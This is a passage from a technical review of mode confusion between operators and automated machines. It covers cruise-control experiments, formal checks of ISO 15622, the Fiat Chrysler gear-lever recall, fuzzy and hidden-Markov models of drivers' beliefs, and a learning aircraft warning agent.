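Task models are good at catching dangers that don't come from the operator misunderstanding the machine. The nurse who entered 10 instead of 20 knew what the enter key did but stopped too soon, so comparing the pump with her user model would have found no disagreement.

These models are weaker at finding problems caused by what the operator expects. The nurse in the pump model acts on the prescription and the display, and except in the generated slips, she reads both correctly and immediately. The model gives her no belief about the pump's mode, so the search cannot check whether her belief matches the actual mode. If a machine changed mode by itself and its operator carried on with the procedure, the search would report a problem only if the result violated a property that the analyst had written.

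On the MD-88, turning the vertical speed wheel during a climb is a normal step, so a task model would not count it as an error. To find the altitude deviation, the analyst would have to add a property about reaching the target altitude, as Campos and Harrison did. A surprise that breaks no safety rule, such as an unexpected but harmless change in the rate of climb, would not show up.

EOFM allows variables for what an operator perceives or remembers, so an analyst could add beliefs by hand. Bolton's generator of wrong actions can make an operator press the wrong key, but it does not change those variables, so unlike Rushby's rule for a forgetful pilot, it cannot make her misremember which mode the machine is in.

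## Adaptive cruise control, tested with drivers

Most of the analyses so far ended with a proof or a counterexample, without testing whether the machine actually confused a group of operators. Eom and Lee (2015), at Kookmin University in Seoul, ran such a test for adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed on a clear road and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. In *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, they checked a typical system for ambiguities, removed them in two ways, and tested the results with 40 drivers.

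### Six states and a few displays

Their machine model has six states:

- *Off*.
- *Armed*: the system is on and waits for the driver to press "set".
- *Speed control*: it holds the set speed.
- *Gap control*: it follows a slower vehicle at a set time gap.
- *Cancelled*: the driver has braked or pressed "cancel". Pressing "resume" brings back the old speed.
- *Override*: the driver is pressing the accelerator. When he releases it, the system takes over again.

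A car's display usually groups these states into fewer modes. Eom and Lee call this grouping an interface model, and it serves as the user model. Two states may share a mode only if the same driver actions are available in both and each action leads from them to states that may also share a mode. This rule is stricter than Heymann and Degani's, but it covers only driver actions. Speed control and gap control can therefore share a mode even though the car switches between them automatically.

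The 2010 edition of ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, has three modes: off, standby and active. Eom and Lee tried these first, grouping armed, cancelled and override under standby. The check failed because pressing "resume" restarts the system from cancelled but does nothing in armed, and the driver sees the same display in both. A driver who presses it in armed may believe that the car is now controlling its speed, and so expect it to slow down if another vehicle cuts in, but it won't.

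They then produced two designs that pass. One keeps the machine unchanged and gives armed, cancelled and override a mode each, making five modes in all. The other changes the machine so that it needs only three modes: off, cancelled and active. Switching the system on now activates it at once, which removes the armed state. Pressing the accelerator now cancels the system, just as braking does, which removes the override state. This change to the accelerator would have prevented Degani's accident on the exit road, because his cruise control could not have come back on by itself.

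### Forty drivers in a simulator

The experiment compared both designs with a four-mode display typical of cars on the road. The four modes are off, armed, cancelled and active, and the display shows override as active. This display fails the check because the actions available to the driver in override differ from those in the other two active states.

The drivers were between 20 and 65 years old and had little experience with any kind of cruise control. After an explanation and some practice, each drove with all three designs, in varying order. Each drive included ten events, such as a car cutting in, a red light or an instruction to switch the system off. After each event the experimenter stopped the simulation, covered the display and asked which mode the system was in. He then uncovered the display and asked again. This gave 800 answers for each design.

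| | Four modes | Five modes | New three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | original | original | changed |
| Passes the check | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong answers, display covered | 16.5% | 16.5% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answers, display visible | 8.3% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Drivers who said they were confused | 19 | 31 | 2 |

Eom and Lee expected the five-mode design to do better than the four-mode one, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.394). The new three-mode design did significantly better than both. All 40 drivers liked the three-mode design best, and 35 liked the five-mode design least.

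The formal check therefore failed to predict the result of one comparison, probably because it treats all incompatible states alike. Not knowing whether "resume" will work is a real problem for drivers, but confusing override with speed control hardly matters, since they can feel whether their foot is on the accelerator. In the four-mode design, drivers mistook active for cancelled in 6.0 per cent of cases, and giving override its own mode reduced the corresponding figure only to 4.8 per cent. The check had done better in an earlier Kookmin experiment, in which the five-mode design caused less confusion than a traditional three-mode display that combined armed and cancelled.

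### Why changing the machine did better

Drivers had the most trouble with the armed mode. When the five-mode display was covered, they misidentified armed in 53 per cent of cases, most often as active. Some assumed that switching the system on also set the speed and started it. The new machine makes this natural assumption true, so these drivers don't have to give it up as they do with the five-mode display.

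Looking at the display helped only partly. The share of drivers who mistook armed for active fell from 35 to 9 per cent, but the share who mistook it for cancelled rose from 11 to 26 per cent. The display distinguished armed from cancelled by the colour of the lettering and by showing a set speed only in cancelled. Eom and Lee think the colours, orange and red, were too similar, and that drivers did not know what the set speed implied. Twenty-five drivers blamed the mode definitions for their confusion in the five-mode design, compared with two in the new design.

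The new design also had an advantage in the scoring, because drivers choosing among three modes have fewer ways to be wrong. Of the 106 wrong answers with the five-mode design, 66 only mixed up armed, cancelled and override, modes in which the system does not control the speed. Without those mistakes, the five-mode design's error rate drops from 13 to 5 per cent, against 3 per cent for the new design. Some of them could still matter, since a driver who confuses armed with cancelled may press the wrong button, but few would lead a driver to rely on a system that is not working.

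The more dangerous mistake is to believe that the system is active when it is not. Eom and Lee do not compare the designs on this, but their tables of answers make it possible:

| Design | Answers when the system was not active | Wrongly "active" |
|---|---|---|
| Four modes | 502 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Five modes | 618 | 24 (3.9%) |
| New three modes | 500 | 17 (3.4%) |

The four-mode figure makes that design look slightly better than it is, because it counts override as active. Even with that advantage, there is no sign that the new machine made this mistake less common. It may have replaced one version of the mistake with another. Drivers can no longer switch the system on and wrongly assume it has started, but they can now press the accelerator briefly, release it and forget that they have to press "resume". Drivers who mistook the cancelled mode for the active one said they could not tell the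 two apart without looking at the display.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of removing armed and removing override, because the new machine lacked both. The experiment also tested beginners in a single session. An owner who uses the system every day might learn what armed means and come to value being able to switch the system on without starting it.

Eom and Lee also describe two earlier attempts to connect designs with drivers' mistakes. Horiguchi and colleagues represented each mode as a list of numbers describing how it responds to inputs, and used the distance between two lists to predict how easily drivers would confuse the modes. They compared the predictions with results from a driving simulator. Furukawa and colleagues tested a system with one mode for high speeds and one for low speeds. Clearly displaying the current mode greatly reduced confusion. Letting the two speed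 ranges overlap also greatly reduced confusion and improved drivers' awareness of the mode, although designers commonly believed it would do the opposite.

### Gaps in the standard

The Kookmin researchers analysed one machine, but a standard covers many, so it can be ambiguous about how a car should behave. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. A *system ambiguity* allows two manufacturers to follow the same standard and build cars that behave differently. An *interface ambiguity* leaves a driver unsure about the internal state of the car. They did not want to remove every ambiguity, because a display that showed everything would give the driver too much information, so they needed a way to find the ones that matter.

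Byrnes and Sturton's *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* gives the full analysis of the 2018 edition of ISO 15622. Their model has seven modes: off, standby, speed control, following, hold (stopped behind a stationary vehicle), override and error. The model includes every possibility where the standard leaves a transition open.

They looked for four of the design flaws on Leveson's list, or close relatives of them, and wrote a property that rules out each one. Three of the properties compare two copies of the system. Let *m* be the mode of a copy, *u* the driver's input, *e* the input from the road and *v* the values of the internal variables, with *m′* as the next mode. *Determinism* requires that

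if *m*₁ = *m*₂, *u*₁ = *u*₂, *e*₁ = *e*₂ and *v*₁ = *v*₂, then *m*₁′ = *m*₂′.

If this fails, even someone who knows everything about the car and the road cannot predict the next mode from the standard. The other three properties are:

- *Consistent behaviour*: the same, except that the two copies need only agree on the internal variables the driver can see. In this model he can see only the speed.
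- *Operator authority*: if both copies are in the same mode and both drivers give the same command, the next mode is the same, whatever the internal variables and the traffic.
- *Direct mode changes only*: there are no indirect mode transitions.

The model checker UCLID searched for violations until none were left. A script added exceptions automatically, whereas Joshi and colleagues had to add them by hand.

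| Property | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | 8 | 8 |
| Direct mode changes only | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 116 | 62 |

A system that breaks determinism also breaks the next two properties, but the table counts each violation only once. The 2019 poster reported fewer violations, with 23 transitions that broke determinism and 52 that broke at least one of the interface properties.

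Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations to seven ambiguities in the standard. One of the two largest is about priority. If a driver presses "cancel" just as the car ahead slows down, the standard does not specify whether the system should go to standby or to following. They propose that errors should take priority, then the driver's commands, then everything else. The other is that the system can leave hold automatically, but the standard does not specify under what conditions.

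They recommend changing the standard to remove four of the ambiguities and leaving three to the display: when hold times out, when an error occurs, and when the car switches between speed control and following. This division is sensible because a display can show drivers which mode the car has entered but can't ensure that manufacturers choose the same mode.

### Which ambiguities could cause a crash

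To separate the dangerous violations from the rest, Byrnes and Sturton put the driver on a road with one car in front and one behind. There are eight scenarios, because the driver either goes straight or changes lanes, and each of the other cars either speeds up or slows down. A table gives the driver's action for each mode he might believe the car to be in. For example, if the car ahead slows down, he does nothing if he believes his car is in following mode, and brakes if he believes it is in standby. If he is wrong about the mode, he notices after 1.5 seconds and corrects himself.

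A second model checker, dReach, solves the equations of motion for the three cars. It compares the set of starting conditions from which a confused driver avoids a crash with the set from which an unconfused driver does. If the confused driver's set is smaller, the violation counts as dangerous. For instance, a driver who believes his car is following when it is in standby can run into a car that slows down in front of him.

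The count depends on the assumptions about traffic and reaction times. The cars start 4.5 metres apart at speeds of up to 40 metres per second. At 30 metres per second that is a gap of 0.15 seconds, so small mistakes will look more dangerous than they would in normal traffic. But the assumption that every driver notices his mistake after 1.5 seconds is optimistic, given that the crew in the Memphis incident flew the wrong way for several minutes.

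The two groups also disagree about whether speed control and gap control can share a display. The Kookmin check allows this because the driver's controls work the same way in both states. Byrnes and Sturton list four dangerous violations that arise when a driver cannot tell which of the two states the car is in. The Kookmin answer seems better for ordinary driving, since a car in speed control should start following by itself as soon as it catches up with slower traffic. But if the sensors have missed the vehicle ahead, a display showing that the car is not following anything could warn the driver in time.

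Byrnes and Sturton's analysis ranks confusions by their possible consequences. They did not test drivers, so the ranking does not account for how often each confusion occurs. The Kookmin experiment measures only that frequency, so a designer deciding what to fix first needs both studies' kinds of evidence.

### A car with eight levels of help

Adaptive cruise control is now one function among several. According to Eom and Lee, Heymann and Degani analysed in 2013 how these functions build on ordinary cruise control, adding adaptive control, stopping and starting in traffic, and automatic lane centring, with navigation as a possible later step. They formally described each stage and worked out how the addition would affect the display. They proposed displays but did not test them with drivers.

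In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO looked for causes of mode confusion in a BMW 740d. (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality", is a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and an HMI is a human–machine interface.) The car's functions range from no assistance to Personal Pilot, which drives in motorway queues at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver does something else. Personal Pilot works only if more than thirty conditions hold, including that the road is dry, the car has enough washer fluid and the driver is not wearing gloves.

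The TNO team drew a state machine from the owner's manual and then drove the car on roads around Düsseldorf. This was an informal version of Degani and Heymann's comparison of a manual with an autopilot, and it also found a mismatch. From the manual, the team expected the car to switch automatically from ordinary steering assistance to a version that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel. Instead, the car displays that the hands-off version is ready and starts it only when the driver lets go. The manual also describes green lights on the steering wheel that show when these functions are active, but during the tests the wheel lit up only when the car was signalling the driver to take over.

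In the most striking event, a driver had just switched on Personal Pilot when the queue ahead began to move and the car prompted him to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened because he was touching the steering wheel too lightly for the car to detect his hands. Under the United Nations regulation for such systems, a driver can take over with the accelerator only while also holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that the regulation may therefore be a cause of mode confusion, and suggest that the car could have told the driver to grip the wheel.

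On another drive, the car announced that Personal Pilot would be "ending soon", without indicating how soon. The driver was watching the road and took over in time, but a driver reading a message might have taken the announcement as a reminder and kept reading.

These were a few drives by people looking for problems, so they show what can happen but not how often. TNO has also developed a questionnaire for larger groups. *Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, published by the Dutch road authority Rijkswaterstaat, describes it as measuring whether drivers find the information from an automated system clear and unambiguous. But a driver can find a display clear and still misunderstand it. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV used a more direct test, stopping a virtual-reality drive and asking which mode the car was in, much as the Kookmin experimenters did.

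Regulators have so far made little use of either. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Who is driving?*, they do not yet seriously consider how well driver and system interact when approving new car types.

### Owners who do not know what they have

All these methods assume that the driver knows the function exists. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 1,487 American owners of cars from 2021 or later. According to a *Consumer Reports* catalogue, all their cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard equipment. Yet 17.1 per cent said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4 per cent said it had no lane keeping assistance.

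Many owners were sure of their answers. They were more confident about lane keeping than about cruise control, although they were wrong about lane keeping more often. Owners who were unsure and wrong tended to say that they had never tried the function or had received no information about it. Those who were confident and right had usually used it. Owners of newer cars did better, with correct answers about lane keeping rising from about 61 per cent for 2021 models to over 90 per cent for 2025 models.

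The catalogue cannot confirm the equipment of each car, so some owners may have been right. The survey also could not detect the more dangerous mistake of believing a car has a function it lacks, because it included only cars that had both functions. The participants came from an online panel and were younger than most buyers of new cars, and Mohammad and colleagues think they probably knew more about such technology than other owners do.

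Not knowing about adaptive cruise control is harmless until the system is switched on. A driver might press the button by accident, or borrow a car in which someone else has left the system running. Because he doesn't know the mode exists, a better display of modes may mean nothing to him.

### Which confusions the models would catch

The cases in this section call for different methods:

| Confusion | Method that could reveal it |
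|---|---|
| "Resume" works in cancelled but not in armed, and both look the same | compatibility check |
| The hands-off function starts only when the driver lets go of the wheel | comparing the car with a user model taken from the manual |
| The car ignores the accelerator because it has not registered the driver's grip | search for hidden conditions, such as the test for consistent behaviour |
| The driver sees the display for armed and takes it for cancelled | experiment |
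| The owner does not know that the function exists | survey |

Whether an analysis finds the ignored accelerator depends on the details of the model. The manual explains that the driver must hold the wheel, so a user model based on it would match the car's behaviour and reveal no problem. The test for consistent behaviour would also miss the problem unless the model distinguished between the driver holding the wheel and the car registering the grip.

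Some mistakes have little to do with what the driver knows. Van der Ploeg and colleagues cite Mica Endsley, who recorded her experiences with a Tesla Model S over six months. The lever for its cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the one for the indicators, and several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. Bolton's generator of wrong actions could reveal this kind of mistake, which comparing the car with a correct user model would not.

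A better display would not have fixed all of these problems. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed drivers using several driving aids and found mode confusion and other errors regardless of the interface. They concluded that drivers' preconceptions about the systems were a major cause.

Analysts can use such findings to add user models to the usual one taken from the manual. The Kookmin answers suggest a model in which switching the system on also starts it, and the Delft survey suggests one in which the function does not exist. A model checker can run each model against the same machine, and the experiments indicate roughly how many drivers each one represents. The figures could also supply starting values for models that assign probabilities to a driver's beliefs instead of assuming that the driver is certain of one mode.

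## An electronic gear selector and uncertain beliefs

In April 2016 Fiat Chrysler recalled more than 1.1 million cars because drivers were getting out without putting them in Park. The cars had an electronic gear lever that sprang back to the centre when the driver let go, so its position did not show which gear was engaged. According to Claims Journal's *Rollaway Risk Prompts Fiat Chrysler Recall of More Than 1.1M Cars, SUVs* (2016), a driver had to push the lever forward three times to get from Drive to Park.

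The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published two reports on the case. The first, *Vehicle rollaway, engine on* (2016), opened a full investigation. The dashboard and lit letters on the lever showed the selected gear, but NHTSA found in tests that the lever was "not intuitive" and gave poor tactile and visual feedback. For the Jeep Grand Cherokee alone, NHTSA counted 306 rollaways after the driver had meant to select Park.

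When NHTSA closed the investigation in June, it had 686 complaints about the recalled American cars, with 266 crashes and 68 injuries. It also knew of a death that month that might be related. Some of the drivers it interviewed had deliberately left the engine running, believing the car was in Park. Others had pressed the stop button and not noticed that the engine was still on. The button was designed not to work outside Park, to remind drivers to shift, but these drivers wrongly believed both that the car was in Park and that the engine was off. The car could also end up in Neutral if a driver tried to select Park at more than 1.2 miles per hour, a feature meant to protect the transmission.

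The manufacturer and the regulator explained the accidents differently. FCA US (2018), the company's American arm, wrote that nobody had found a mechanical or electronic defect in the lever, and attributed the accidents to "the driver's decision to exit the vehicle" without checking the gear or setting the parking brake. NHTSA thought the design appeared to violate basic guidelines, including the one that controls should work as people expect. Both accounts fit a lever that worked as its designers intended. But NHTSA also reported that the design had led to more errors in shifting to Park, and carelessness alone could explain that only if the buyers of these cars were more careless than other drivers.

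The company changed the software but not the lever. If the driver presses the stop button when the car is almost stationary, the car now shifts to Park and turns off the engine. It also shifts to Park if the driver has unbuckled, opened the door and released the brake. Like the three-mode cruise control that the Kookmin drivers preferred, the new software makes the car behave as drivers naturally assume it does.

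Electronic rotary selectors drew complaints similar to those about spring-loaded levers. In December 2016 NHTSA began investigating 43 rollaways in Ram and Dodge vehicles with a rotary selector. The drivers also said they had shifted to Park.

### A driver who is never in doubt

Suppose an analyst writes a user model for the lever from the owner's manual. The gears are in the order Park, Reverse, Neutral, Drive, and each step of the lever shifts to the next gear in that direction. The machine works the same way, so a search of the composite model finds no error states and no blocking states. The model leaves out the driver's difficulty in knowing how far he has just moved the lever.

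The earlier methods can represent this only crudely. Degani and Heymann's masking would turn one, two and three steps into a single event, as if the driver could not tell them apart. Rushby's rule for a forgetful pilot would let the driver's belief change at any moment. Both methods would report confusion after almost every lever movement, without distinguishing likely mistakes from unlikely ones.

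The user model would also still be in exactly one state at a time, so it could not represent a driver who thinks the car is probably in Park but might be in Reverse. This matters for safety because a driver with doubts may look at the dashboard before getting out.

### A number for every gear

In 2022 Matthew Bolton, Elliot Biltekoff and Kevin Byrne proposed the fuzzy mental model finite state machine, a user model that allows for such doubts. It uses fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a category to any degree from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The user model has a degree of membership for every mode instead of being in one state.

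*A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction with Fuzzy Logic* (Cui, 2024) applies this to the Fiat Chrysler lever. It represents the belief of a driver who is fairly sure that the car is in Park as four degrees of membership: 1.0 for Park, 0.01 for Reverse, 0.2 for Neutral and 0.01 for Drive. These can add up to 1.22 because degrees of membership, unlike probabilities, do not have to add up to 1.

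The driver's idea of his own action is fuzzy too. When he pushes the lever up one step, Cui gives "one step up" a membership of 0.9 and "two steps up" 0.2. "One step down" also gets 0.2, if the numbers are in the same order as Cui's list of inputs.

After each movement, the model works out a new membership for every gear. Let *m*(*y*) be the old membership of gear *y*, *i*(*e*) the membership of input *e*, and *φ*(*y*, *e*, *x*) the degree to which the driver thinks that input *e* leads from gear *y* to gear *x*. The new membership of *x* is

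*m′*(*x*) = 1 − ∏ (1 − *m*(*y*) · *i*(*e*) · *φ*(*y*, *e*, *x*)),

where the product ∏ runs over every combination of old gear and input. Multiplying the three numbers is the model's version of "and": the driver thought he was in *y*, and thinks he did *e*, and thinks this leads to *x*. The rest of the formula is its version of "or", which combines all the routes to the same gear.

### One push from Neutral

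Suppose the car is in Neutral and the driver leans towards believing that it is, with a membership of 0.5 for Neutral, 0.4 for Reverse and zero for the other two gears. He pushes the lever up one step, which puts the car in Reverse. The input memberships below are Cui's, but this example assumes the starting beliefs and also the values of *φ*, which Cui does not give. The driver knows the order of the gears perfectly, so *φ* is always 1 or 0, and he knows that pushing past Park leaves the car in Park.

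| Gear he thought he was in | What he thinks he did | Where that leads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse (0.4) | one step up (0.9) | Park | 0.36 |
| Reverse (0.4) | two steps up (0.2) | Park | 0.08 |
| Reverse (0.4) | one step down (0.2) | Neutral | 0.08 |
| Neutral (0.5) | one step up (0.9) | Reverse | 0.45 |
| Neutral (0.5) | two steps up (0.2) | Park | 0.10 |
| Neutral (0.5) | one step down (0.2) | Drive | 0.10 |

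Three routes lead to Park, so its new membership is

1 − (1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.10) = 0.47.

Each of the other gears can be reached in only one way, so its probability is still the one in the table. The driver now thinks Park is slightly more likely than Reverse, at 0.47 to 0.45. He had the right gear in mind before he moved the lever but now has the wrong one, even though he knows how the selector works and is fairly sure that he moved it one step. An ordinary user model would have changed from Neutral to Reverse when the car did.

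The margin is small, however. If the driver had no idea what two steps up from Reverse would do, that row would disappear, Park would fall to 0.42, and he would be right again. If he had been certain of Neutral at the start, Reverse would have been 0.9 and Park only 0.2.

### Three kinds of confusion, found by random runs

Cui's tool runs a fuzzy user model alongside an ordinary machine model and looks for three kinds of confusion:

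- In a *dominant error state*, the gear with the highest membership is not the gear the car is in.
- In a *nondeterministic confusion*, more than one gear seems plausible to the driver.
- In a *vacuous confusion*, no gear does.

Cui's printed condition for the second kind, nondeterministic confusion, would be true in every state, apparently because of a mistake. *Designing Safe and Robust Human-machine Interactions with Fuzzy Mental Models*, a poster from the same project by Bolton, Kang and colleagues (2024), defines it as several states having memberships above a threshold that the analyst chooses. At a threshold of 0.4, the driver in the example has a nondeterministic confusion as well as a dominant error. At 0.5, a vacuous confusion replaces the nondeterministic one.

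The tool generates random sequences of lever movements rather than searching every behaviour. Cui ran 1,000 sequences of ten movements each in 25 seconds. A common dominant error was the one in the example, where a driver shifts up once from Neutral and believes he is in Park while the car is in Reverse. Cui suggests that such errors happen when drivers push less hard than they realise or think they have made a movement that they have not.

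With six possible inputs there are about 60 million sequences of ten movements, so the runs covered at most one in 60,000. This is enough to find common errors, and Cui reports that fewer or shorter runs found similar ones, but it cannot show that an error never occurs. How often an error appeared in the runs also doesn't indicate how often it would occur on the road, because drivers don't move the lever at random.

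An exhaustive check of short sequences would have been easy. There are only 1,296 sequences of four movements, and at the speed Cui reports, the tool could run all of them in about 13 seconds. Longer sequences are harder to cover because memberships can take any value between 0 and 1, so a search might never run out of new states.

Cui lists a model checker for fuzzy models as future work, and the poster, presented in November 2024, still includes automated verification among its research tasks. An undated project page, CMU SODA's *A Formal Approach to the Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction*, is labelled "Alloy Model Checking". The project may be automating verification with Alloy, a tool that searches for counterexamples up to a chosen size, but the page describes no results from it.

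The driver in Cui's published model never looks at anything, and his beliefs change only when he moves the lever. This is a larger gap for this case because the model cannot test whether the lit letters, the dashboard display or the warning chime would have corrected his beliefs. NHTSA's investigation was largely about why those cues had not corrected real drivers.

### A hidden Markov model of the driver

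Another way to represent an uncertain driver is with probabilities. In *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, Janssen, Boyle and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between states nobody can see directly. Each state produces visible signs with certain probabilities. Here the hidden states are the car's modes, and the signs are the driver's beliefs.

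The model needs two sets of numbers. The probability that the car goes from mode *i* to mode *j* is *a*ᵢⱼ, and the probability that the driver believes in mode *k* while the car is in mode *i* is *b*ᵢₖ. For every mode *i*,

Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 and Σₖ *b*ᵢₖ = 1.

If a car spends 10 per cent of its time in some mode, and for 30 per cent of that time drivers wrongly believe that the car is steering, then they hold this false belief for 3 per cent of all driving time. (The figures are invented.) A fuzzy model has no equivalent calculation.

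Janssen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false belief. In a *false alarm*, the driver thinks he has to act when the automation is already doing the job. In a *miss*, he thinks the automation is doing a job when it isn't. Their example of a miss, which resembles the gear lever case, comes from the Tesla Model S. On the car they describe, pulling a lever once starts adaptive cruise control, and pulling it twice quickly also starts automatic steering. If the driver pulls twice but the car registers one pull, he may stop steering when the car isn't steering either, and realise this only when it fails to follow a bend.

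In a hidden Markov model, the driver's belief depends only on the car's current mode, not on what he believed a moment earlier, so the model cannot directly represent a mistake that carries over from one action to the next. Janssen and colleagues work around this by splitting modes according to how the car reached them. Cruise control becomes three modes: one the driver intended, one he reached by a failed double pull, and one he reached by turning the wheel in the belief that this would switch everything off. This works for a few known mistakes, but every history the analyst wants to distinguish adds modes. The fuzzy model carries the driver's doubts forward automatically, as the push from Neutral showed.

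### Vagueness and probability

A man of medium height may be tall to degree 0.6. This is different from a 60 per cent chance that he is tall. Probability applies when a question has a definite answer that we do not know, but "tall" has no sharp boundary, so we could measure him to the millimetre and still not know whether to call him tall.

A car is in a definite gear, so probability seems the natural way to represent the driver's belief about which one. Vagueness seems to better describe his idea of "one push", since a push can be long or short, firm or feeble. Cui argues for fuzzy logic on the grounds that human reasoning is itself vague, whatever it is about, which is a psychological claim that needs evidence from people.

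In the worked example, the choice makes little difference. If we scale the driver's starting beliefs and the input memberships so that each set sums to 1, we can treat them as probabilities. The three routes to Park are mutually exclusive, since a driver who was in Neutral was not in Reverse, so we add their probabilities instead of using the fuzzy "or".

| Gear | Fuzzy membership | Probability |
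|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Reverse | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Neutral | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Drive | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both calculations put Park first. They would differ more for a driver who has no idea where the lever is. He may find all four gears plausible (nondeterministic confusion) or none of them (vacuous confusion). A fuzzy model can give every gear 0.9 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so they would be 0.25 for every gear in both cases. Whether this distinction justifies a new kind of model depends on whether drivers in the two cases behave differently, for instance in how likely they are to check the display.

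### Where the numbers would come from

Cui chose the memberships for the gear lever by judgement. Cui's paper and the project's poster both list getting them from human subjects as future work. In a slide for the same meeting, Kang and Bolton (2024) claim an "unprecedented ability to accurately capture human mental models", which is premature without such data. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as an unsolved challenge across the field.

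The probabilities are easier to measure, at least in principle. Janssen and colleagues wrote that nobody had estimated them exactly, and suggested watching for actions that make no sense if the driver knows the mode. But the Kookmin experiment had already measured something very similar. It found that 35 per cent of drivers mistook armed for active, which is an estimate of one *b*ᵢₖ. This figure describes a group, so it could mean that about a third of the drivers were certain and wrong, or that all of them were unsure and about a third guessed "active".

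Accident reports are less useful for this purpose. NHTSA's 686 complaints are about one for every 1,200 cars recalled in the United States, but nobody recorded how many times drivers shifted to Park, or how often they made a mistake and noticed it in time.

A more basic difficulty is that a degree of membership predicts no particular frequency, so it is not obvious what result would show that Cui's 0.2 was wrong. If 0.2 were the probability of mistaking one step for two, an experimenter could test it by having drivers push the lever a few hundred times and asking what they had done. *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (2023) converts medical experts' verbal ratings of how strongly one factor influences another into fuzzy values. Drivers could similarly rate each gear from "definitely not" to "definitely", but the analyst would still have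 to decide what number "probably" stands for.

One experiment could test both the fuzzy model and the probabilities. Experimenters would stop drivers after a gear shift, cover the display as the Kookmin experimenters did, and ask for a separate rating of each gear. They would then uncover the display and have the drivers carry on and park. If the drivers' ratings added up to far more or far less than 1, and the total helped predict who looked at the display before opening the door, that would be a good reason to prefer memberships. Otherwise, probabilities would work just as well and be easier to check.

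## A learning aircraft sensor and a simulated driver

In all the cases so far, the machine's rules stayed the same, though the operator's beliefs about them might be wrong. A machine that learns from its operator can change its responses from one week to the next, so an accurate user model may become inaccurate even if the operator forgets nothing.

Strictly speaking, a learning machine is still a state machine, but its state includes the numbers it has learned as well as its mode. If *s* is the mode and *w* stands for those numbers, each event *e* can change both:

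*s′* = *f*(*s*, *e*, *w*) and *w′* = *g*(*w*, *s*, *e*).

A model checker could in principle search all the pairs (*s*, *w*), but there are usually far too many. A manual has a similar problem, because it can describe the machine's responses only for particular values of *w*, which differ between aircraft.

Suppose a system warns the pilot when two position sensors disagree, and learns to stop giving warnings that the pilot keeps rejecting. At first, silence means that the sensors agree. Later it may also mean that they disagree by an amount the pilot has dismissed before. Another pilot who takes over the aircraft has rejected no warnings and has no reason to suspect this. American airworthiness rules for large aircraft require equipment's behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and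 Machines*). It is not obvious how a system like this would comply.

Formal work on learning machines is fairly rare. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues reviewed 181 papers in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) and found 31 that dealt with a component based on machine learning or a similar technique. Two other projects from 2025 also include the human. One sets fixed limits on what an aircraft can learn, and the other learns a model of a driver and uses it to compute how a car should respond to the driver.

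### An aircraft that learns when to warn

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a software agent that helps the pilot of a small passenger aircraft flying into a city. The aircraft can get its position from GPS, a laser scanner (lidar) or an inertial measurement unit, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. Tall buildings can disturb GPS, so the agent compares the three sources and warns the pilot when the one in use seems unreliable. The pilot can agree or disagree with the warning.

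The agent sorts the size of each error into four ranges, and learns only in the middle two:

| Error range | Does the agent warn the pilot? |
|---|---|
| Normal | never |
| Level 1 | depends on the pilot's past responses |
| Level 2 | depends on the pilot's past responses |
| Safety | always |

This restriction is sensible. The agent should never learn to ignore the largest errors, however often a pilot rejects warnings, so a manual can still describe the agent's behaviour at both ends of the scale.

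For the middle ranges, the display shows what the agent has learned. A bar next to the warning icon has a section for each range, coloured red if the agent will warn and green if it will not. Any pilot, even one who has just taken over the aircraft, can update his knowledge by looking at the bar. Like Rushby's light for the MD-88, it helps only someone who looks at it and understands it.

### A contract for the pilot

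The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* found that most formal approaches run into state explosion because they analyse the human and the machine together at a single level of detail. It recommended contracts as a remedy. A contract for a component consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The analyst then tries to prove that the guarantees together imply what the whole system has to do. In simplified form:

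*G*(pilot) ∧ *G*(agent) ⇒ system requirement.

The proof uses only the contracts, so it does not need to cover everything that happens inside the agent or the pilot's head.

Ganeriwala and colleagues wrote the architecture in AADL, a language for describing embedded systems, and the contracts in a tool called AGREE. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), which covers an earlier stage of the project, explains that AGREE translates the model into another language, Lustre, and passes it to a model checker and an SMT solver.

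The agent's contract includes these guarantees:

- It does not judge a sensor unreliable if the error is in the normal range.
- It judges a sensor unreliable if the error is in the safety range.

The pilot's contract guarantees that he responds to a warning within a given time, so it is closer to a single-step task model than to a user model.

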